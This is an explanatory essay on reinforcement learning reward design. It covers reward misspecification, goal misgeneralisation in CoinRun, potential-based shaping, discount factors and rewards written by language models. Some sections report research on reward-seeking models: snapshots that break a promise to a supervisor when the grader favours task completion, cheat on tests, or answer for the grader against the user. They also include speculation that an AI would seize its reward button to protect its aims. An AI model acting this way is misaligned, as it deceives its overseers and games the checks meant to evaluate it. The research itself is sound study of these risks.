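Irpan's essay describes two well-known training runs that got stuck. In one, HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, was rewarded for its forward speed. It was trained with Normalized Advantage Function, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions, and learned to move forward while lying on its back.

Irpan offers a best guess at how this happened. During random movement, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall. From there, one strong push produced a backflip, which earned a little more. Once the robot was reliably landing on its back, it was easier to learn to shuffle along in that position than to get up and run. If this account is right, each change raised the return without leading towards running.

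The other run used Reacher, a two-part arm that is penalised for the distance between its tip and a target, and slightly for effort. The network's initial random weights happened to produce near-maximum forces in one direction or the other, which made the arm spin at high speed. Stopping the spin would have taken several unusual actions in a row, which the policy never produced. This is the same difficulty as in the 20-step chain, on a smaller scale.

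Both stories come from single runs in the early years of the field, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. It seemed to Irpan at the time that poor local optima were much more common than exploitation of the reward.

It can be hard to tell a badly defined reward from a correct one that the agent failed to optimise. A colleague of Irpan's trained an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, and the agent learned to leave at once. Irpan lists this among badly defined rewards, but the reward may have been correct. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal, which is 20 steps away by the direct route. The optimal policy then scores 8, while leaving at once scores about 0. But suppose that early in training a successful search takes 50 steps and scores 5, while a failed one lasts 100 steps and scores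 −10. Searching then beats leaving only if it succeeds about two times in three. Until the agent is that good, it scores more by walking out, and once it learns to do so it gets no more practice at searching.

### Several policies can earn the maximum

Better optimisation would help all of these robots, but it cannot help when the intended policy and an unintended one both earn the maximum expected return in training. That return depends only on what a policy does in the situations that training includes, so even a learner with the strongest guarantee described in the first section could end up with either policy.

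The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to collect a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and a level also ends after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like and test it on new ones.

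*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents could still run, jump and avoid obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The reward for the coin was correct throughout, but in training, "collect the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same actions and the same return. In the same study, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

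An agent that runs right will collect some coins just because they are in its way. To allow for this, the 2021 study measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin a little less often, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. When the coin's position was random, the standard agent got it in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points above the study's baseline of 55.5%. A second agent, which used a method called ACE, continued to learn in the new levels without receiving any reward there. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16.2 points above the baseline.

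More varied training helps too. In the 2021 study, agents ignored the coin less often when a larger share of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which the training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. This was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in new levels.

Varying the training levels helps because it reduces the reward the unintended policy earns, though the difference can be small. Suppose 2% of training levels have a misplaced coin, and an agent that always runs to the right collects half of those coins by accident. It earns 99% of what a perfect coin collector earns. Always running to the right is no longer optimal, but a learner that stops 1% short of the maximum could still have learned it. Adding a few unusual levels can therefore turn a problem of misgeneralisation into one of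 incomplete optimisation.

Whether a policy has misgeneralised also depends on what the designer intended. In one test from the 2021 study, an agent had to choose between lines and gems. Choosing gems counts as an error only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines.

Two policies can also earn the same reward while behaving differently during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives the example of code generation, where a clean solution and a brittle one that merely passes the tests can get similar rewards. If the designer would reject the brittle code, this reward is wrong by the definition used here, since one of its optimal policies does something unintended in training. In CoinRun, by contrast, nobody could tell the two policies apart until someone moved the coin.

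### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

The CoinRun agents learned to pursue something that accompanied reward. A policy might instead come to pursue reward itself, and seize control of its own reward signal if it got the chance. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward is unlikely to be the main aim of a policy trained with a method such as PPO. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

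The main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button, which delivers reward, whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The argument has five premises:

1. Reward changes the policy's parameters. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. These changes build on what the network is already computing. When the robot puts trash away, its network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations.
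3. Early in training, there is no special reason for the network to represent reward. If the robot works in a blue room, every success also comes with blue walls, and nobody expects it to develop a love of blue walls.
4. Selection for high reward is equally strong selection for anything that always goes with high reward. If the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as much.
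5. By the time the robot can work out what the button does, it already has other aims, such as putting trash away. Pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and weaken those aims, so a robot that plans ahead will leave it alone.

The first premise follows from the policy gradient formula. PPO's policy network takes the state as input, and the reward affects the network only through the size and direction of its updates. Switching off the reward after training therefore doesn't change how the policy acts.

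The second premise is an empirical claim about neural networks, and Turner has since weakened it. He originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but later acknowledged in a correction that this isn't true of policy gradient methods in general. The third premise depends on what the network has learned before its first reward. A network with random weights has no concept of a grader, whereas a pretrained language model has been trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning. Turner says the essay doesn't analyse pretrained language models, and adds that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more than the narrower thoughts that each task needs.

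CoinRun is a clear case of the fourth premise, since its training selected equally for finding coins and for going right. Turner makes the same point with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, yet most human desires are for other things. Selecting for reward during training therefore doesn't by itself imply that the resulting agent pursues reward, though this doesn't settle what any particular agent will do.

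Under the fifth premise, the robot could still take control of the button. Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with prompting many of these ideas, says an AI would probably want this control to prevent unwanted changes to its aims. Turner holds the overall view tentatively, and expects intelligent agents to value reward somewhat, but not as their primary motive.

### Do convergence theorems settle the matter?

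Turner also argues that the convergence theorems, which seem to guarantee that a learner ends up maximising reward, don't apply to a sensible learner "even in spirit". According to the theorems, if a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, value iteration would carry its value back from state to state until the agent travelled there to take it. But the theorems require the learner to try every action, which a sensible learner never does, because a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

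One commenter on the essay accepts that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but is sceptical about the particular departures from optimality that Turner relies on, because deep reinforcement learning normally uses gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward.

Turner is right that no theorem forces PPO to seek the button, but the lack of a theorem doesn't show that it won't. The outcome depends largely on whether the robot can reach the button during training. If it can, and pressing the button gives more reward than working, the optimal policy in the training environment presses it. The reward as installed is then wrong by the definition used here, and the robot leaves the button alone only while it hasn't discovered what pressing it does. If the robot can't reach the button, the theorems don't cover it, because they concern only the states and actions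 of the training environment. A policy could be optimal in all of those and later either press the button or leave it alone.

### When training might favour reward-seeking

Training can select policies that pursue reward. These policies may have an advantage, because a policy that works out what earns reward can do well on tasks it has no specific skill for. *Physics of RL* explores when this advantage would be decisive, using a toy model that sorts a policy's attempts by whether its reasoning is about getting reward.

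Suppose, as a simplification, that attempts involving such reasoning earn 0.1 more reward than the others, and that the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of p, the share of attempts that involve it. The gradient is then p(1 − p) × 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, p needs about 1,080 updates to grow from 1% to 50%, and about 10,100 to reach 50% from 0.1%.

Meanwhile, the policy also gets better at the task in the ordinary way. If this closes the gap after 100 updates, p will have grown only from 1% to 1.1%. It then stays there, because the gradient is zero once both kinds of attempt earn the same reward. But reasoning about reward might carry over between tasks in a way that specific skills don't. If the policy trains on many tasks in parallel and their updates to p add up, about 11 tasks are enough for p to reach 50% within the 100 updates. If p starts at 0.1%, it takes about 100 tasks.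 The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off, in which more varied training makes up for a lower starting probability.

The result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task through either reward-seeking or ordinary skill never helps with the other. A commenter objects that the model leaves out the extra effort of reasoning about reward. If that reasoning only works by drawing on the ordinary skill, the commenter argues, the extra step is not worth taking, and training should develop the skill instead.

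This is consistent with the CoinRun results, where variety improved the agent's behaviour because moving the coin made running right earn less than collecting it. Adding tasks doesn't make reward-seeking earn less than doing as intended. A competent reward-seeker earns as much as a policy that does what the designer intends when the reward is right, and more when it is wrong. Varied training can therefore remove many accidental goals but leave reward-seeking in place.

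Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously some closely related motivations, which are about as plausible and carry different risks.

### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

A policy that does what its designers intended and one that seeks reward may behave identically in ordinary tests. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what a language model treats as true about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

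Researchers wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbook passages containing false claims about preferences, then trained two copies of a model on them. In one experiment, the first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards one style of Python code while users prefer another, and the second copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers measured how much more often the first copy used the first style than the second copy did. The difference is 0 if the model ignores both preferences, 100 percentage points if it always follows the grader's and −100 if it always follows the users'.

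Using two copies rules out simpler explanations. A model that has just read a lot about a coding style might use it more because of that recent exposure, or because it infers that users like the style too. Here both copies read about both styles, and the documents described the grader and the users as preferring different ones.

The researchers applied this to snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users or developers rose during the run, though its strength varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and an invented EU law, the model's tendency to follow one over the other changed comparatively little.

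A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but could only complete its task with that tool. The documents described a grader that rewards either completing the task or honesty, with OpenAI's leadership wanting the opposite. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

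| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise least often of all when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Further training had made its honesty depend more on the grader. The gap between the two versions of the documents is more informative than the separate percentages, because the documents themselves affected those percentages. On the early snapshot, both versions lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, perhaps because any long discussion of honesty makes a model more honest.

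The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right target each time on short Python tasks. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

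Turner's case was already least certain for language models trained on many tasks, and these results weaken it there. One transcript fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. A user asked for an odd number, stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, and the late snapshot answered 4. But the researchers picked that example by hand, and their measure doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results also don't show what a correct reward would have done. If some graders in the o3 run rewarded unintended behaviour, they would have given an advantage to any policy that worked out what they rewarded.

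The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes language models seek reward.

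The day before, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research had published a mathematical framework for such questions in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The team verified it in experiments on different training pipelines and models.

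### Telling the causes apart

A developer who sees unintended behaviour can often find the cause by comparing its score with that of the intended behaviour. An example of the intended behaviour could come from a person, a hand-written program or a planner. The developer runs the example in the training environment and scores it with exactly the reward that the learner received.

| Observation | Likely cause |
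|---|---|
| In training, the unintended behaviour scores at least as high as the intended behaviour | Wrong reward |
| In training, the intended behaviour scores higher, but the policy doesn't produce it | Failed optimisation |
| The policy behaves as intended in training but not in new situations, where the same reward would give it a lower score | Misgeneralisation |

For HalfCheetah, this means comparing the speed of the robot on its back with that of a normal runner. If the runner is faster, the policy was stuck in a local optimum. If the robot moves faster on its back, the reward was wrong, because it measured speed when the designer wanted running. The delivery robot that earned 9 is an example of failed optimisation, although a larger penalty for hurting people would also have helped.

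Comparing the returns of the intended and learned behaviours must use the same discount factor and time limit as training. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fiftieth move is worth only 0.0057 at the start, less than a distraction that gives 0.01 on the first move. Without discounting, the intended behaviour would score higher, and the developer would wrongly blame the optimiser for missing it. For SAC, the developer can also score both behaviours with and without the entropy bonus. If the intended behaviour scores higher only without the bonus, the bonus is the cause.

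Small differences in average return take many episodes to detect. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 10 on average, the learned policy earns 9.9, and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 5. By the formula in the previous section, detecting the difference with 80% probability needs about 39,000 episodes of each behaviour.

Further training can confirm the diagnosis. The developer can train a network to imitate the intended behaviour and then continue with the original reward. If the policy keeps that behaviour, it had probably been unable to find it from its old starting point. If the policy drifts away and its return rises, some other behaviour earns more reward. If it drifts away and its return falls, the optimiser is unstable. To check for misgeneralisation, the developer changes one feature at a time, such as the position of the coin in the CoinRun experiments, and sees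 which feature the policy follows.

Sometimes no example of the intended behaviour exists, such as when the task is too hard for people. The learner's own best episodes, which Berseth used to measure unused experience, can then serve as a substitute if they show what the designer wanted. They can show that optimisation failed, but not that the reward is correct, because an unintended policy that the learner never tried may earn more reward.

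Reward-seeking is the hardest to diagnose, because the policy can score well and behave as intended in every test it treats as graded. Stating a false preference in the prompt is an unreliable test, since a capable model may recognise it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a model sided with the users over the grader, and the reason it gave in its reasoning was that graders would reward this choice.

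## Should the learner be given the designer's true objective as its reward?

A developer who has traced unintended behaviour to failed optimisation can improve the learner or change the reward. Changing the reward may help even when it is correct. No other reward could make a perfect learner do better, but a real learner may hardly be able to learn from the reward that most accurately expresses the goal. A different reward may lead it to a policy that is better by the designer's own standard.

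### The optimal reward problem

Let J(π) be the designer's objective, a score for a finished policy π. Let T be the learning algorithm with all its settings, and T(r) the policy it produces from the reward r. The optimal reward problem is to find

r⋆ = argmaxᵣ J(T(r))

which is the reward whose resulting policy scores highest on J. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) uses this form for a learner that routes traffic between satellites. Because the formula includes the algorithm, the best reward can differ from one learner to another. If T always finds an optimal policy, training on J itself solves the problem. Otherwise J is just one candidate.

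*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) measured how much it can help to give the agent a reward other than the designer's true one. The agent is a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the true reward is 1 per worm.

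In one experiment, the bird knows its position and whether it is hungry, but it can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It can plan any number of steps ahead, using a learned model that treats these observations as the whole state. The researchers rewarded it for eating and for novelty, and searched for the best weights by simulating the bird with many different ones. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. The novelty of taking an action in a state was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state.

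| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designed reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The unbounded agent remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The bird given the true reward did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because its model predicts food where it last ate, and the next worm never appears there. The designed reward keeps the bird moving through all the corridors. Because the worms keep moving, the bird has to keep exploring forever, so the designed reward does more than speed up learning.

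The same reward would be a bad choice for a perfect optimiser, which could also collect the novelty bonus by walking into walls it hadn't walked into recently.

In the planning experiment, the bird sees everything but looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no look-ahead, it acts at random whatever the reward. With eight steps or more, it can always foresee a meal, so the true reward already produces optimal behaviour and a designed reward no longer helps. In between, the designed reward helps greatly, sometimes as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limitations, with the largest benefit for agents that are neither helpless nor perfect.

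Most of these environments were small and built to expose a particular weakness, and the researchers usually tuned the reward in the same environment where they tested it. Two results suggest that the effect is broader. A reward tuned for a room with a dark area, where the bird loses track of its position, also worked in another room with a strong fan. The bird earned 0.078 per step there with the tuned reward and 0.034 with the true reward, while the optimum was 0.083. On Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing upwards, rewarding the height of the tip helped a Q-learning agent at every resolution of its value estimates except the coarsest.

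### Bonuses that an agent can collect forever

A designed reward can also make the best policy worse. Suppose a goal worth 10 lies ten steps ahead. To encourage exploration, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for visiting a square off the direct route, and the agent can return to that square every two steps by circling. With γ = 0.9, the two options are worth

- circling forever: 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … = 0.81 / 0.19 ≈ 4.26
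- going straight to the goal: 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.49

Circling earns more than reaching the goal, although each bonus is only a tenth of the goal's reward. A better learner would not help, because it would learn to circle more reliably.

In the classic case, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

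The same mistake still happens. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write a reward for DoorKey, a puzzle in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the model's rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. An agent trained on it with PPO learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

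### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle agent collected reward by circling because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalized for moving away. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to give guidance without rewarding such circling. Its method is the potential shaping mentioned in the first section, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. The potential Φ(s) can be a guess at how close state s is to success. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

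Over an episode of T moves, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first move cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. This telescoping leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same in an endless task with a bounded potential, because γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows.

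A policy can't influence where it starts, so this shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The ranking of policies and each policy's suboptimality therefore stay the same, and a reward that was correctly specified or rank-correct remains so. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other form of shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. A designer who wants to use another form must know enough about the environment to rule out a change in the optimal policy.

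In the circling example, the designer could give the bonus square a potential of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and every other square 0. Entering the square then still gives a reward of 1. Leaving it one step later gives −1/0.9, which is exactly −1 after discounting, so the learner gains nothing by circling. If the designer left out the factor γ and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a potential of 1, entering would give 1 and leaving would give only −0.9 after discounting, so the learner would gain 0.1 from each circle.

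Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition on the final state applies even when a time limit cuts an episode off. Without it, an agent could gain by waiting in a promising state until time ran out.

Later researchers extended the formula. It still leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the potential varies over time, provided each addition uses the potentials at the right moments. Letting the potential depend on the action as well is riskier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method meant to convert any bonus into such a potential, and a 2022 analysis showing that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

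### What shaping speeds up

Shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s) under every policy, so V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s) and the advantage does not change. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that the policy gradient is therefore unchanged too. A learner with exact advantages would make the same policy updates with or without shaping, so shaping would not speed up its learning.

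Shaping helps because real learners have inaccurate critics. In the 20-step chain from the section on exploration, let the potential be k/20 after k right actions, with γ = 1. A new critic that predicts 0 everywhere gives every right action a one-step advantage estimate of +0.05 and every wrong one an estimate of 0 or less, so the policy gets a useful signal long before its first success. But as the critic learns the true values of the shaped task, the estimates approach the true advantages, which are tiny as long as the policy rarely finishes the chain. The policy therefore has to improve before the critic becomes accurate.

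*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping produces the same updates as removing the shaping and adding Φ(s) to each state's initial Q-values. The agent also behaves identically if it chooses actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as ε-greedy does. With a table, the designer can therefore set better initial Q-values instead of shaping the reward. Shaping is more useful with a neural network, whose initial predictions are hard to set directly.

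The equivalence also means that a good potential can fail, even V⋆, which seems ideal because it gives every optimal action a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action a negative one. Müller and Kudenko tested V⋆ on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned the task quickly when the initial Q-values were 0, but when they were all −1 or all +1, it still hadn't learned it after 100,000 steps. When the values start at −1, the first action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it is a bad one, so the agent keeps repeating it. When they start at +1, every untried action looks better than the optimal one, so the agent has to try them all.

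Shaping can also change the policy a learner has when training stops, so the designer still has to test different potential functions.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

If the best reward depends on the learner, a reward that works well with one algorithm may work badly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the objective is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

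A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true objective gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. After removing functions that were obviously wrong, the researchers had 5,196 to compare. They trained Q-learning agents on each one with several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the functions by the agents' cumulative score on the true objective during training. Training takes longer for PPO and two other deep methods, so for those they compared only 107 functions, all written by people.

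The table shows how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C (a simpler policy gradient method) | 107 | 0.25 |
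| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |

The other three pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and −0.01. A correlation of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another at γ = 0.99, it also does so at γ = 0.8 only about 53% of the time.

Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each score is an average of ten runs. But the differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases many more times. A reward function that gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise had an average true score of roughly 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and 13,000 at γ = 0.99, over 1,000 runs each.

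### How experts write rewards

The same researchers asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. Each person chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the ten best earned a bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true reward, yet 97% of participants added guidance of their own.

The researchers checked each final reward by computing an optimal policy for it with value iteration and scoring that policy on the true objective for every placement of the food and water. By this test, 53% of the 30 rewards did not encode the task. Most of these failed only when the food and water were in opposite corners, since 83% of the rewards were right for the easiest placements.

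The main cause was that people judged states one at a time and ignored how rewards add up. One participant thought it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and gave that state a reward of 1. The participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and penalties for the two thirsty states. Although each number looks sensible on its own, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns a steady 0.3 and avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food. About 83% of the participants reasoned about states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

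The study also reports that 68% of experts overfitted their reward to their algorithm. That is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right for at least the easiest placements. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and Double DQN. They counted a person's final reward as overfitted if an earlier one clearly beat it with at least one of the three algorithms. One person's discarded reward scored 138,092 with Double DQN, while their final reward scored 1,031.

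This test is rather loose. A person could fail it by picking the final reward carelessly, without having fitted anything to an algorithm, and three algorithms give three chances to fail. The large comparison of reward functions is better evidence that overfitting is possible, while the study of experts shows that people often abandon rewards that would have worked well elsewhere.

Overfitted rewards also make research results harder to interpret. If a team tunes a reward for its own method and then tests another method with it, the other method may do worse because of the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one as a setting of the algorithm.

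### Choosing the discount factor

The discount factor γ used in training can differ from the one in the designer's objective. Textbooks usually present γ as part of the task, and it can be, for example if money today is worth more than money next year. But *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that deep networks generally train more stably with γ below 1 even if the objective has no discounting. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) leaves γ out of the task and treats it as a setting of the algorithm that reduces noise but adds some bias.

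Lowering the discount factor γ can change which policy is best. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A careful policy succeeds 90% of the time after 50 steps, and a hasty one succeeds 70% of the time after 10. At γ = 0.99, the careful policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54, and the hasty one has 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.63. A designer who cares only about the success rate has given the learner the wrong objective without changing the reward. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that this distortion depends on episodes ending early. If every episode has the same length and gives a reward only at the end, discounting multiplies all returns by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change.

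In this example, the careful policy has the higher discounted return once γ exceeds about 0.994. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that any finite collection of tasks with limited length has such a threshold, above which policies that are optimal with discounting are also optimal without discounting. The proof doesn't guarantee that the threshold is low enough for stable training.

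A higher γ also makes loopholes more valuable. If the bonus in the circling example were 0.5, circling would be worth 2.13 at γ = 0.9, less than the goal's 3.49. At γ = 0.99, circling would be worth 24.6 and the goal only 9.04.

The case for a lower γ is that distant consequences are harder to estimate. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes a bound by Jiang and colleagues from 2015 for an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the true horizon, h the shorter horizon that corresponds to the discount factor used for planning, and ε the sampling error of the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most

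H − h + 2εh²

The difference H − h is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and 2εh² is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model for too long. For a fixed ε, the bound is smallest at h = 1/(4ε), or at the true horizon if that is shorter. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the best h is 25, so the agent should plan with a discount factor of 0.96. With sixteen times as much data, ε falls to 0.0025, and the agent should use the true 0.99. The bound is very loose, since at ε = 0.01 it allows a loss of 87.5 out of a possible return of 100. Still, in experiments the best discount factor also rose as the model improved.

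Learners without a model can also benefit from a lower discount factor, γ. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several bootstrapping methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty to the critic's loss, similar to those used to prevent overfitting elsewhere in machine learning. How much this helps depends on the amount and spread of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which used Double DQN to tune another algorithm, found that larger discount factors helped the agent plan over long horizons but made learning less stable. The most effective learner kept γ at 0.99 and instead shifted all rewards by an adaptive constant.

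Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends. If episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for surviving and a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly, so either can change the optimal policy.

### Rewards that language models write

Finding a good reward by trial and error takes people a long time, and language models can now do much of the work. In Eureka, an influential system by Ma and colleagues, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a learner trains on each, and the model receives the best one's results before writing the next batch. This directly searches for a solution to the optimal reward problem. Newer systems mainly organise the search better. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a tree so that the model can return to earlier ideas.

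*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts the model to invent a new one, cautiously refine the best one, or combine two good ones. It tries 80 rewards per task over five rounds. On six simulated robot tasks, it averaged 2.49 and Eureka averaged 1.46, on a scale where training on the sparse true reward scores 0 and training on the human-written reward scores 1.

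A single task, opening a cabinet, accounts for much of that average, because the human-written reward did very badly on it. Without that task, the new system's average is 1.36. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the system chose its reward by testing 80 candidates on the metric used for the final score, while the human rewards came with the benchmark. After the first 16 candidates, the system's reward for the four-legged Ant robot was still worse than the human one.

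The language model's first attempt is unreliable. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for a PPO agent in several grid puzzles, either in one attempt or with up to three rounds of revision after short trial runs. The table shows the percentage of episodes that the agent solved at the end of training, averaged over ten seeds:

| Puzzle | True reward only | One attempt | With revisions | Human-written |
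|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On DoorKey, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between different generated rewards but only 0.3 points between training runs on the same reward. A developer who gets a bad result there should therefore rewrite the reward before trying another seed.

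Revision itself helped less than the table suggests, because the prompts for revision also listed common mistakes and the prompts for single attempts did not. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same information, across three language models and two puzzles, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to come from warning the model about known mistakes, such as giving a reward at every step.

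These generated rewards have no protection against loopholes because they don't have to take the form of a potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026) add this protection in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A vision language model compares pairs of images from the training run and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a potential from these comparisons, and SAC trains on the true reward plus the shaping. The potential improves during training, so the method recalculates the shaping for every step in SAC's replay buffer after each update.

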